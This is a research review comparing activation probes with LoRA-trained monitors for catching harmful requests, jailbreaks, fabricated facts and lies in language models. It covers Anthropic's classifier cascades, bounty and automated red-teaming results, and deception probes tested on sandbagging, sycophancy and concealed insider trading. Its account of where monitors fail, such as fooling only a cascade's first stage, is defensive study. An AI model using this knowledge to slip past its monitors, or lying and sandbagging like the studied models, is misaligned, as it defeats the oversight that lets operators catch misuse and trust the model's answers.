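Kramár and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned model of any size, with LoRA or otherwise, so their study can't show whether retraining would beat the rolling probe. It does show that long prompts alone are not a good reason to retrain, because either a different probe or longer training data cut the miss rate from 88% to 3% or less. Changing the probe is the sensible first step, since it avoids the 22-fold increase in training cost that comes with longer data.

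The obvious next step for multi-turn attacks is to collect more training data, because the 41 examples in the training set were too few to show what a probe could learn from conversations. Prompted Flash, with the same unchanged weights, missed about half as many of these attacks as the probe did, which suggests that the model can recognize many of the attacks the probe missed. Some of that gap may exist because Flash flags more readily, since it also flagged 19.67% of harmless security conversations, compared with the probe's 11.48%. A probe that reads the model's activations after a written question, like the suffix probe that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested, might recover some of the difference with less compute than running Flash as a separate monitor.

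Whether to retrain is a more open question for adversarial prompts. None of the probes had any in their training data, so adding them is still an untested option that would take less compute than retraining the model. But even prompted Flash missed a fifth of the new adversarial prompts, so there is less reason to think the unchanged model is enough. A fair test would give a probe and a LoRA monitor the same adversarial training examples and compare them on attacks that neither had seen. Even if the LoRA monitor did better, an ordinary one would have to process the whole prompt again, which takes a lot of compute when the prompt is a million tokens long.

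## Anthropic's deployed classifiers: human attackers against probes and fine-tuned models

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested their bioweapon monitors only on attacks aimed at other classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later tested monitors for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replayed saved attacks to compare a probe with fine-tuned classifiers, and they paid people to attack four complete monitoring systems. The saved attacks could not adapt to the monitors being compared. The human attackers could adapt, but because they attacked whole systems, their results cannot show how much of the protection came from the probe.

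Most of these monitors are exchange classifiers, which read the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Sharma and colleagues' earlier system classified prompts and replies separately, so it could miss harm that is apparent only in combination.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished reply

The probe uses activations from Claude Sonnet 4, the monitored model. Like the eight-window probe that He and colleagues later built, it joins the activations from every layer, gives each token a linear score and averages the scores over 16 tokens. Again, m_t is the average at token t.

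The training rule differs from theirs. It deals with the problem that each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to make a prediction at every token. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would label the same opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to output a probability near 0.5.

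Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight each position by how harmful the probe thinks it is:

a_t = exp(m_t)/(exp(m₁₆) + … + exp(m_T))

loss = a₁₆ℓ₁₆ + … + a_Tℓ_T

Here ℓ_t is the usual penalty for a wrong or unconfident prediction. It is −log σ(m_t) if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − σ(m_t)) if it is harmless.

For example, suppose a harmful exchange has 1,000 positions that score −5, followed by 50 that score +3. A plain average of the penalties is 4.77, almost all of it from the harmless opening, so training would push the scores there upward. With the weights, the opening gets only 0.7% of the total weight and the loss is 0.08. If the exchange is harmless and the 50 high scores are a false alarm, the plain average is 0.15 and the weighted loss is 3.03. The weighted loss therefore adds little penalty for low scores on a harmless opening but a large one for false alarms, which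 suits a monitor that can cut off a reply with a single flag. Giving low scores to an entire harmful exchange wouldn't reduce the loss either, because if every position scored −5, the weights would be equal and the loss would be 5.

Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse, as did probes that read fewer layers. The probe that read all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks. In deployment, a running average replaces the 16-token window so the server has to store only one number between tokens.

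The researchers labeled the training data with probabilities from another classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, so the probe was trained partly to match the outputs of a retrained version of the model it reads. But yes-or-no labels worked about as well, so an operator would not need to train such a classifier first. The researchers trained the probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding more did not help.

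### Replaying 7,000 saved exchanges

The replay test used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who try to break a system at its developer's invitation. The researchers chose red-teamers whose exchanges they had never used for training. Language models graded how much harmful detail each reply contained. The researchers set every monitor's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point. They note that this may make the attack success rates look too low. A flag near the end of a reply could come after the model has given harmful details.

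The probe was compared with two exchange classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of that size. The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and nearly matched the Haiku one, while adding almost no computation.

But the probe also flagged more benign scientific requests. The three monitors had equal false-positive rates on ordinary chats, but not on scientific ones. Raising the probe's threshold until it flagged no more benign scientific requests than the Haiku classifier would also have let more attacks through, perhaps enough to change the ranking. He et al. found a similar weakness in their own probes, which did far worse when the harmless examples were biology or chemistry conversations.

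The comparison also mixes model size with retraining. The probe used activations from Sonnet 4, a larger and stronger model than Haiku 4.5. The classifier that supplied the training labels also came from Sonnet 4 and would have been a fairer comparison, but it was not among the baselines. In the earlier bioweapon study, which compared monitors on one large model, full fine-tuning beat every probe. The replay test therefore doesn't show that leaving a model unchanged is as good as retraining it.

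As in that study, the saved attacks may have favored the probe, because Anthropic's earlier systems relied on fine-tuned classifiers and people adjust their attacks to the monitor they face.

### Why the probe was a better partner than a second classifier

The researchers then combined pairs of monitors by averaging their scores before the sigmoid:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Pairing the two fine-tuned classifiers helped much less, even though it needs more computation.

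The likely reason is that the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. If two monitors' errors have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ, the error of their equally weighted average has a standard deviation of

s·√((1 + ρ)/2)

Suppose each monitor scores harmful exchanges two standard deviations above the threshold on average, with normally distributed errors. Each monitor alone would miss 2.3% of attacks. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging the two scores would still miss 2.0%, but with a correlation of 0.5 it would miss only 1.0%. These correlations are invented for illustration, but on the saved exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than the two fine-tuned classifiers did.

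That measurement supports the explanation but doesn't fully establish it. It correlates the monitors' scores, which is not quite the same as correlating their errors, and two monitors can disagree simply because one is noisier. The smaller classifier was also weaker than the probe, so it had less to add to a pair in any case. The probe reads a larger model, so its different mistakes may come from that model rather than from the lack of retraining. Pairing the Haiku classifier with a fine-tuned classifier as accurate as the probe would help separate these explanations.

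The researchers chose α for each pair to minimize the attack success rate on the test set itself, so every combination looks somewhat better than it would on new attacks. This probably matters little for the pair of the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones.

The idea of combining the two kinds of monitor dates back to at least 2024, when *Activation Monitoring*, a workshop paper, reported that probes' errors were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers. It also found that monitors reading activations resisted attack better at every level of attacker access. Later results have sometimes been less favorable to probes. For example, Google's selected Gemini probe missed 42% of new adversarial prompts.

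### The final cascade

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a low threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The probe's score gets slightly more than half of the weight in the final decision, whereas in many cascades the second stage decides alone. If the probe gives an exchange a score of 4 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is 0.85. With a threshold of zero, the system would refuse this exchange, though the classifier alone would have allowed it. An attacker who has learned to fool the classifier therefore still has to lower the probe's score.

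As in any cascade, an attacker can get through by fooling the first stage alone, but this is harder when that stage escalates more traffic. Anthropic ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so an attacker has to stay below a much lower threshold to avoid the classifier than to avoid a refusal.

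The savings come almost entirely from running the classifier less often. Let c be the compute needed to run the Haiku classifier on every exchange. An earlier two-stage system ran the smaller fine-tuned classifier first, which took about a third of c, and escalated 10% of traffic, for a total of about 0.43c. The final system uses a probe first, which takes almost no compute, and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. Its total is therefore about 0.055c, roughly an eighth of the earlier system's and an eighteenth of c. On the saved exchanges, a similar cascade did better than the Haiku classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute, which implies that it escalated only about 1%, several times less than the deployed system does.

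According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4. The post also reports 87% fewer refusals than with the original classifiers, a drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with Anthropic's later version of those classifiers, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the drop is about 32%.

### Live attacks on four systems

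In the live tests, red-teamers tried to make a guarded model answer eight target questions. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $25,000 in some campaigns and $35,000 in others. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The detail requirement matters because an attack can get past a monitor but make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another.

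Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mainly compare vulnerabilities per thousand queries, because some systems received far more attacks than others. The table gives each system's computation relative to the first system's.

| System | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
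| One exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two fine-tuned exchange classifiers in a cascade | Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it, and the one successful method took 30 hours to find. No one found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets all eight questions answered in at least half the detail. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against the first system, which took an average of 27 hours to find, and one against the single exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

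However, one vulnerability is too few to show that the probe made the system safer. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. The evidence is modest even in comparison with the first system. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance that the last one had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because these calculations treat queries as independent, while one person may send thousands to develop a single attack.

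The evidence for reading prompts and replies together is stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate. Under the same assumptions, chance would produce a difference that large in their favor less than 5% of the time.

The campaigns also differed in ways that the rates do not correct for. The last two systems each guarded a newer model than the first did, although the researchers argue, citing Sharma and colleagues, that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. For the last two campaigns, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers practice questions with the grading criteria, and shifted the rewards toward attacks that worked on more questions. The practice material should have made attacks easier to develop, while the new rewards may have discouraged people from submitting partial successes.

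The final system also refused more traffic than the two-classifier cascade, 0.050% compared with 0.036%. The traffic came from different models and periods, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a stricter threshold could explain some of the final system's lower vulnerability rate. The clearest benefit of replacing the first fine-tuned classifier with a probe is therefore that it cut computation by a factor of eight, and there was no sign in the live attacks that the system had become easier to break.

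Anthropic writes in its post that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can trick the model's output more easily than its internal representations. The saved exchanges don't test this claim, since nobody adapted them to the probe. The live tests don't either, because they paired the probe with the classifier, so nobody attacked a probe alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier warned that probes might be more vulnerable to direct attacks.

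### Automated attackers

Human red-teaming may also understate what a determined attacker can do. No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The rate in the table excludes the jailbreaks they found.

Newer results make the limitation more serious. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with human submissions to bounties on its bioweapon classifiers, which ran between April 20 and September 11. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of production classifiers, making 24 pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

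The update gives no vulnerability rate, so its results can't go in the same table as the earlier ones. But they mean that a low rate from human attackers is weak evidence of safety against automated ones. They also make it easier to settle the question that the human campaigns left open, because repeating the same automated attack on a probe, a fine-tuned classifier and the combination would test each monitor against an equally skilled attacker and produce far more than one or two successes to compare.

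### Monitors in use in late 2026

Anthropic still combined a probe with a classifier in September 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity to a separate trained language model. The outputs of the probe and the language model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. On most interfaces, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, takes over flagged requests.

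The probe's task seems to have shifted from detecting harmful exchanges in the weapons system to detecting a topic in the cybersecurity system. This is closer to OpenAI's 2025 approach, described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, in which a fast classifier checked whether content was about biology before one that used more compute assessed it. A topic is probably easier to detect from activations than harmful intent is, and harder for an attacker to hide. But the second stage has to separate attackers from the many people who do legitimate security work. Anthropic trained its classifier partly on attacks from automated red-teamers and gave extra weight to long agentic tasks.

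False alarms remained a problem. Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Anthropic says it accepted a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, while it worked to improve the classifiers' accuracy.

Outside testers found few weaknesses. Trajectory Labs worked for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, although four of its sessions produced one with another model's help. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it considered usable as a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan obtained useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. These tests were far smaller than the bounty campaigns. At the rate of the weakest system in the table above, the two labs' combined 13,200 queries would produce an average of only 0.25 vulnerabilities. The tests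 differed from the campaigns in subject and in definition of success, but finding no universal jailbreak in so few attempts is weak evidence that none exists.

Anthropic's updates during the year also show why success against a known attack can mislead. In July, the company brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier after a reported jailbreak had led to US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. Like the results on the 7,000 saved exchanges, this figure measures resistance to known attacks, and the rate could be very different against an attacker who uses another technique.

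By November, Anthropic was also reporting that its Fable 5.2 model blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards as strong as before, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Probes and separate classifiers suit this arrangement because the company can tighten or relax them for one group of users without changing the weights both products share. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

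OpenAI faces similar demands. Its *Path to Astra* concludes that the Astra model has reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that its safeguards must therefore hold up against malicious users.

A monitor can also miss misuse because it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover contractors' exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. During development, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had found that bugs in the surrounding software let attacks through regardless of how good the classifiers were. They recommend testing the whole system, since neither a better probe nor more retraining would fix such a gap.

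## Fabricated facts: adapting the model that is being monitored

A language model that invents a court case or a date is wrong, but not necessarily lying. It may never have learned the correct answer, and its activations need not reflect any intent to mislead. A detector of fabricated facts, usually called hallucinations, is therefore not a deception monitor. The study by Obeso and colleagues is still relevant here because it compares a linear probe with a LoRA probe on the same model and training data, and measures how the LoRA updates affect that model's answers.

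### A label for every token

The researchers asked five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, for long, detailed answers on topics such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity (a name, date, number or citation) and marked it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two categories as fabricated. They labeled every token in a fabricated entity 1 and all other tokens 0.

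The labels cost about $0.70 per answer and contain many mistakes. When the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages, the annotation process caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the entities the researchers had left unchanged.

An entity can be wrong in only one place. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the last token, "02", although all the tokens carry the label 1. The loss therefore has two parts:

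L_probe = (1 − ω) · Σ_i c_i ℓ(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ_s ℓ(y_s, highest p_i in s)

The first sum runs over tokens and the second over entities. Here p_i is the probe's probability at token i, y is the label, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong or unconfident prediction. The weight c_i is 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens lie outside any entity. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later only from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

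Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of the false claim "born in 2002" probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9 of being fabricated. The average token penalty is 2.10, and training to reduce it raises the scores on harmless words like "in". The entity penalty is only 0.11 because it depends only on the highest score. If the date were correct, the same 0.9 score would give an entity penalty of 2.30.

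### What the adapter does to the model

The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way up the model. To limit changes to the replies, Obeso and colleagues penalized the KL divergence between the adapted model and the original. At each position in a text, this compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. It takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the adapted model makes each token, and averages over the tokens that the adapted model might choose:

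L_KL = (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_v p_new(v) · log(p_new(v)/p_old(v))

total loss = (1 − λ) · L_probe + λ · L_KL

The sums run over the T positions and over every token v in the vocabulary. If the original model is evenly split between two tokens and the adapted one favors the first by 55% to 45%, the divergence is 0.005. A 72% to 28% split gives 0.10.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's, so 50% means equal quality. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

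| Monitor | AUROC | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.8535 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.8938 | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.8939 | 0.0506 | 32.5% | 67.6% |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.8898 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

Without a penalty, LoRA detected more fabrications but made the model clearly worse. A penalty weight of 0.5 removed the damage and kept 90% of the gain in AUROC, so most of the changes that help the probe must have little effect on which token comes next.

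The win rate of 52.8% isn't good evidence of an improvement. At λ = 0.9999, where the adapted model should be almost identical to the original, the win rate was 46.3%. Its confidence interval excludes 50%, so these intervals evidently miss some of the variation. The drop to 35.9% is much too large to dismiss as variation of this kind.

The study's main detection results come from another setting, with a weight of 0.01 on ordinary next-token prediction instead of KL divergence. That adapter had a win rate of 34.4%, so an operator could not reasonably leave it switched on. The original models also wrote the test answers, so the AUROC figures measure detection by an adapted model reading text it did not write.

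With the probe on the final layer and little regularization, the adapted models sometimes became more cautious, which may be a welcome side effect. One cited a medical study and then wrote that it could not find the study. This evidence is anecdotal, and the researchers did not see the effect with the probe in its usual place.

Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) deliberately sought such an effect in *RAGognizer*. They trained LoRA updates both to detect unsupported statements and to write good answers, using questions paired with documents. On Llama-2-7B, AUROC rose from 78.9% to 89.6%, and the rate of fabrication fell from 57% to 13%. Ordinary LoRA training on correct answers did not improve detection. Half of the questions had no answer in the documents, so part of the improvement came from learning when to decline. Keeping the model able to write lowered AUROC only slightly on Qwen3-4B,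 to 92.7%, compared with 93.7% for the best version trained only to detect.

### Medical text and mathematics

If adaptation had distorted the model's features, LoRA's lead should have shrunk on unfamiliar data. Obeso and colleagues tested this on medical questions from HealthBench and on mathematics problems, neither used for training. For mathematics, the monitor had to identify solutions with wrong final answers. The table also includes two kinds of familiar data, long answers (LongFact) and trivia questions. The last two columns give the share of fabrications caught at a 10% false-positive rate.

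| Test | Model | AUROC, linear | AUROC, LoRA | Caught, linear | Caught, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| Long answers | 70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 64.5% | 72.3% |
| Trivia | 8B | 0.918 | 0.965 | 76.5% | 90.6% |
| Trivia | 70B | 0.948 | 0.983 | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| Medical | 8B | 0.856 | 0.896 | 58.4% | 68.0% |
| Medical | 70B | 0.873 | 0.906 | 64.8% | 71.2% |
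| Mathematics | 8B | 0.845 | 0.885 | 57.4% | 69.1% |
| Mathematics | 70B | 0.864 | 0.875 | 68.8% | 64.8% |

On medical text, LoRA kept nearly all of its lead, but this is a mild shift because the training prompts already included medical topics. On mathematics, a harder test, LoRA helped the 8B model as much as it had on familiar data. On the 70B model, it raised AUROC by only 0.011 and caught fewer wrong solutions at a 10% false-positive rate. That shortfall may be due to chance, since it would amount to four solutions if the model got 100 of the 500 test problems wrong.

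LoRA led on AUROC in trivia and mathematics, where the researchers labeled answers by comparing them with known correct ones. A LoRA probe has more freedom to learn an annotator's habits, such as marking obscure but true facts as fabricated, and these results help to rule that out as the reason for its lead.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) applied the released LoRA probes to other datasets of long answers, where they did little better than guessing and were no more robust than ordinary probes. The LoRA probes had about 10,000 training examples, while the ordinary probes had 1,800.

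The scoring may have contributed to this result, because the evaluation treated each whole answer as a single entity. If an answer contains 20 correct entities and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm, 88% of such answers would have at least one false alarm. But Obeso and colleagues also scored each mathematics solution by its highest-scoring token and still got good results, so the scoring probably isn't the whole explanation. The evidence supports LoRA's advantage on some new subjects, but not on long answers in general.

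Even the better figures are too low for many uses. The 10% false-positive rate applies to each entity, so in an answer with 20 correct facts, the monitor would wrongly flag two on average.

### Reading another model's text

A LoRA probe can also check text that a different model wrote. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of their five models and tested it on the other models' answers. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. The probes must therefore rely mostly on signs of fabrication that a reader can find in the text, rather than on a signal internal to the model that wrote it.

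Probes on larger models did better, although their adapters also had more weights. Text from larger models was harder to check, perhaps because a smaller model hasn't learned some of the facts that a larger one gets right. An operator can therefore adapt a different model from the one being monitored, but the adapted model should probably have learned at least as many facts.

The disadvantage of using a separate model is the extra computation. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses separate models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to check another model's answers against source documents. Most of the computation goes into running the model that supplies the probe's activations, since the probe itself takes less than half a millisecond.

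### Three ways to run the adapter

An operator with a LoRA probe can leave the adapter on while the model writes, switch it on for a second pass over the finished text, or install it on a separate copy of the model. An operator with a LoRA lie detector has the same options.

| Deployment | Changes the replies? | Extra computation | Can it stop a reply midway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | yes | very little | yes |
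| Second pass | no | the model reads the exchange again | usually not |
| Separate copy | no | a second model runs, with its own memory | yes, if it keeps up |

If the adapter stays on, every update to the monitor also changes the model that users talk to, so the operator has to test the model's answers again. Obeso and colleagues tested this setup with λ = 0.5 on short factual questions, stopping Llama-3.3-70B whenever the monitor scored a token above 0.5. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but correct answers also fell, from 212 to 96.

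Running the monitor in a second pass leaves the model's replies unchanged, and activated LoRA can reuse the stored keys and values with a small loss of accuracy. Greenewald and colleagues found that on unfamiliar jailbreak data it caught 86.3% of attacks with 1.3% false positives, compared with 89.8% and 1.1% for ordinary LoRA. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* describes reuse in the other direction, where the monitor reads a prompt first and the base model can then use the same stored keys and values to write its reply.

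A separate copy avoids both problems if the operator can afford to run it. It can read the reply as the model writes it, and the operator can update it at any time.

### An adapter beside the model

Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) combined some of these advantages in *LoRA-Guard*, a monitor for harmful content. They gave the model two paths, one for writing and one for moderation, so that the adapter never affected the replies. They reported better results than existing monitors while adding 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters. However, as Alderete and colleagues noted, the base models and data also differed in some comparisons, including this one.

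Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, run both paths at the same time with ToRA, a method for assistants that run on a user's own device. When a model writes for one user, the device spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and its arithmetic units are partly idle. ToRA uses this spare capacity. Halfway up the model, it copies the current token's activations and passes the copy through the same weights with LoRA updates added. For earlier tokens, the second path reads the keys and values the original model has already stored. The original model never reads from the second path, so its replies do not change.

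On Qwen3-0.6B with 2,000 tokens of context, ToRA added 3.5% to the time per token, while a separate monitor of the same size added 86%. Sharing the stored keys and values did not reduce accuracy. F1 on replies was 81.4 with sharing and 81.2 when the adapted path kept its own. ToRA's speed advantage may shrink for a company that serves many users at once, because its processors have less idle capacity.

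This study also compared LoRA with a probe on the same data. A small neural network reading three fixed layers reached an F1 score of 72.5 on replies and 81.3 on prompts. ToRA reached 81.5 and 86.7. The gap is large, but the probe may not have been strong. SingProbe, a released probe that reads the same three layers, scored 77.6 and 83.0 with its own training data, which closes more than half of the gap on replies without changing the model.

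Qwen3-0.6B is also very small, and its fixed activations may represent harm poorly. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the probe's score rose from 0.68 to 0.73 as the underlying model became more capable. LoRA's advantage might therefore shrink on larger models. The fabrication results support this only weakly, since LoRA's lead on long answers fell only from 0.040 at 8 billion parameters to 0.038 at 70 billion.

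Adapting only the top half of the model worked nearly as well as adapting every layer. At a 5% false-alarm setting, ToRA caught 83.5% of harmful replies as they appeared, compared with 84.5% when Zibakhsh and colleagues adapted the whole model. The bioweapon study reported a similar result from retraining final layers on a separate branch.

The labels mattered much more than the depth. With labels only at the end of each text, ToRA caught 19.9% of harmful replies in the same streaming test, although its accuracy on complete replies was about the same. Labels at 128 other positions in each reply raised the share of harmful replies caught to 83.5%.

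Obeso and colleagues found another case in which LoRA alone helped little. When they asked the two Llama models whether particular sentences in the models' own long answers contained a fabrication, AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68, and training LoRA updates to answer "yes" or "no" barely improved it. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, found that completing a sentence worked better than a new classification head. But the tasks differ, because a harmful request can be judged as a whole, while a long answer can mix true and false statements.

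A probe with more capacity might reduce the need to adapt the model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes hallucination probes from Goodfire that contain attention layers. One probe finds the tokens in an entity, and another judges whether the entity is fabricated. Obeso and colleagues compared LoRA only with a linear probe, so their results do not show how much of LoRA's lead would remain against a probe with attention layers.

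## Lies: probes against detectors trained with LoRA

A language model lies when it states something false while believing the opposite. Annotators can check the statement against the facts, as Obeso and colleagues did for fabricated names and dates, but they have to infer the belief. Mistakes in that inference affect every result on lie detection. Probes and LoRA detectors both do very well on the kinds of lie in their training data and much worse on others. The main studies of the two methods used different models and different lies, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

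### How researchers decide that a model lied

The usual way to label lies is to ask the model the same question twice. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first ask it neutrally and take the answer as the model's belief. They then ask again under pressure, such as a threat or a role that gives the model a reason to lie. If the second answer contradicts the first, GPT-5 reviews the case using the correct answer and other background information. This review changed about 25% of the labels. The choice of labels mattered most for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, because a hint from the user can also change the model's answer at random.

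Even a clear contradiction may not be a lie, for two reasons that Hopkins and colleagues take from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025). The false answer may be a reflex, much as a stick insect misleads predators without planning to. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes, especially if it assigns the model a character to play.

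Researchers disagree about how to treat such characters. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe it. They reason that users see the same false content either way. But a definition that ignores the intent to mislead can include too much. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives an example from *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a collection of honest and lying responses. The model wrote that Ankara is in Turkey, said it would now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then placed Ankara in Luxembourg. *Liars' Bench* counts this as a lie, although the reply could hardly mislead anyone.

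Some labels are simply wrong. One part of *Liars' Bench* uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. A model counts as lying if it answers correctly when the wording is harmless and incorrectly when the wording suggests that someone will cause harm. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had another model check the supposedly correct answers in the Llama-3.3-70B examples. It disagreed with 34% of the labels on lies and 13% of the labels on honest replies. If all those labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would get a measured AUROC of only

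1 − (0.34 + 0.13)/2 = 0.765

A low score on such data could therefore come from the labels as easily as from the detector.

### A probe trained on opposite instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained their best-known probe without any labeled lies. They gave Llama-3.3-70B pairs of conversations, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers supplied the same factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, word for word in both conversations.

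They discard the last five tokens, which would reveal whether the statement is true. They then train a logistic regression on the activations at each remaining token to predict which instruction the model received. The method assumes that an instruction to deceive creates an intent to deceive, which the model represents the same way when it deceives for other reasons. The probe scores a new response by averaging the scores of its tokens.

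The tests included concealed insider trading, characters with a reason to deceive someone, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of responses in unrelated chats, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

The reported catch rates now look too high. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce them only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores pooled across chat responses, when it should have averaged the scores within each response first. Pooling gives long responses more weight, so a group of short responses can all cause false alarms while barely affecting the threshold. Correcting the mistake lowered the share of deceptive responses caught on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%, but doesn't affect AUROC.

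### Lying or disobedience?

In the probe's training data, every "deceptive" example follows an instruction to deceive. The probe could therefore detect the instruction, or the model's compliance with it, instead of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Llama-3.3-70B answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once as the character. In a harder version, they placed both answers under the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed which answer was false.

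In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule. For example, when the answer to 7 + 6 had to be in square brackets, the probe scored "(13)", which is correct, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the rule.

The table gives AUROC for five linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The first two come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The third, from Cooney and colleagues, uses the model's activations at its answer to the question "did you lie?" The fourth, from Cundy and Gleave, is trained on true and false replies to the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the fifth.

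| Training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the character's prompt | Correct answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
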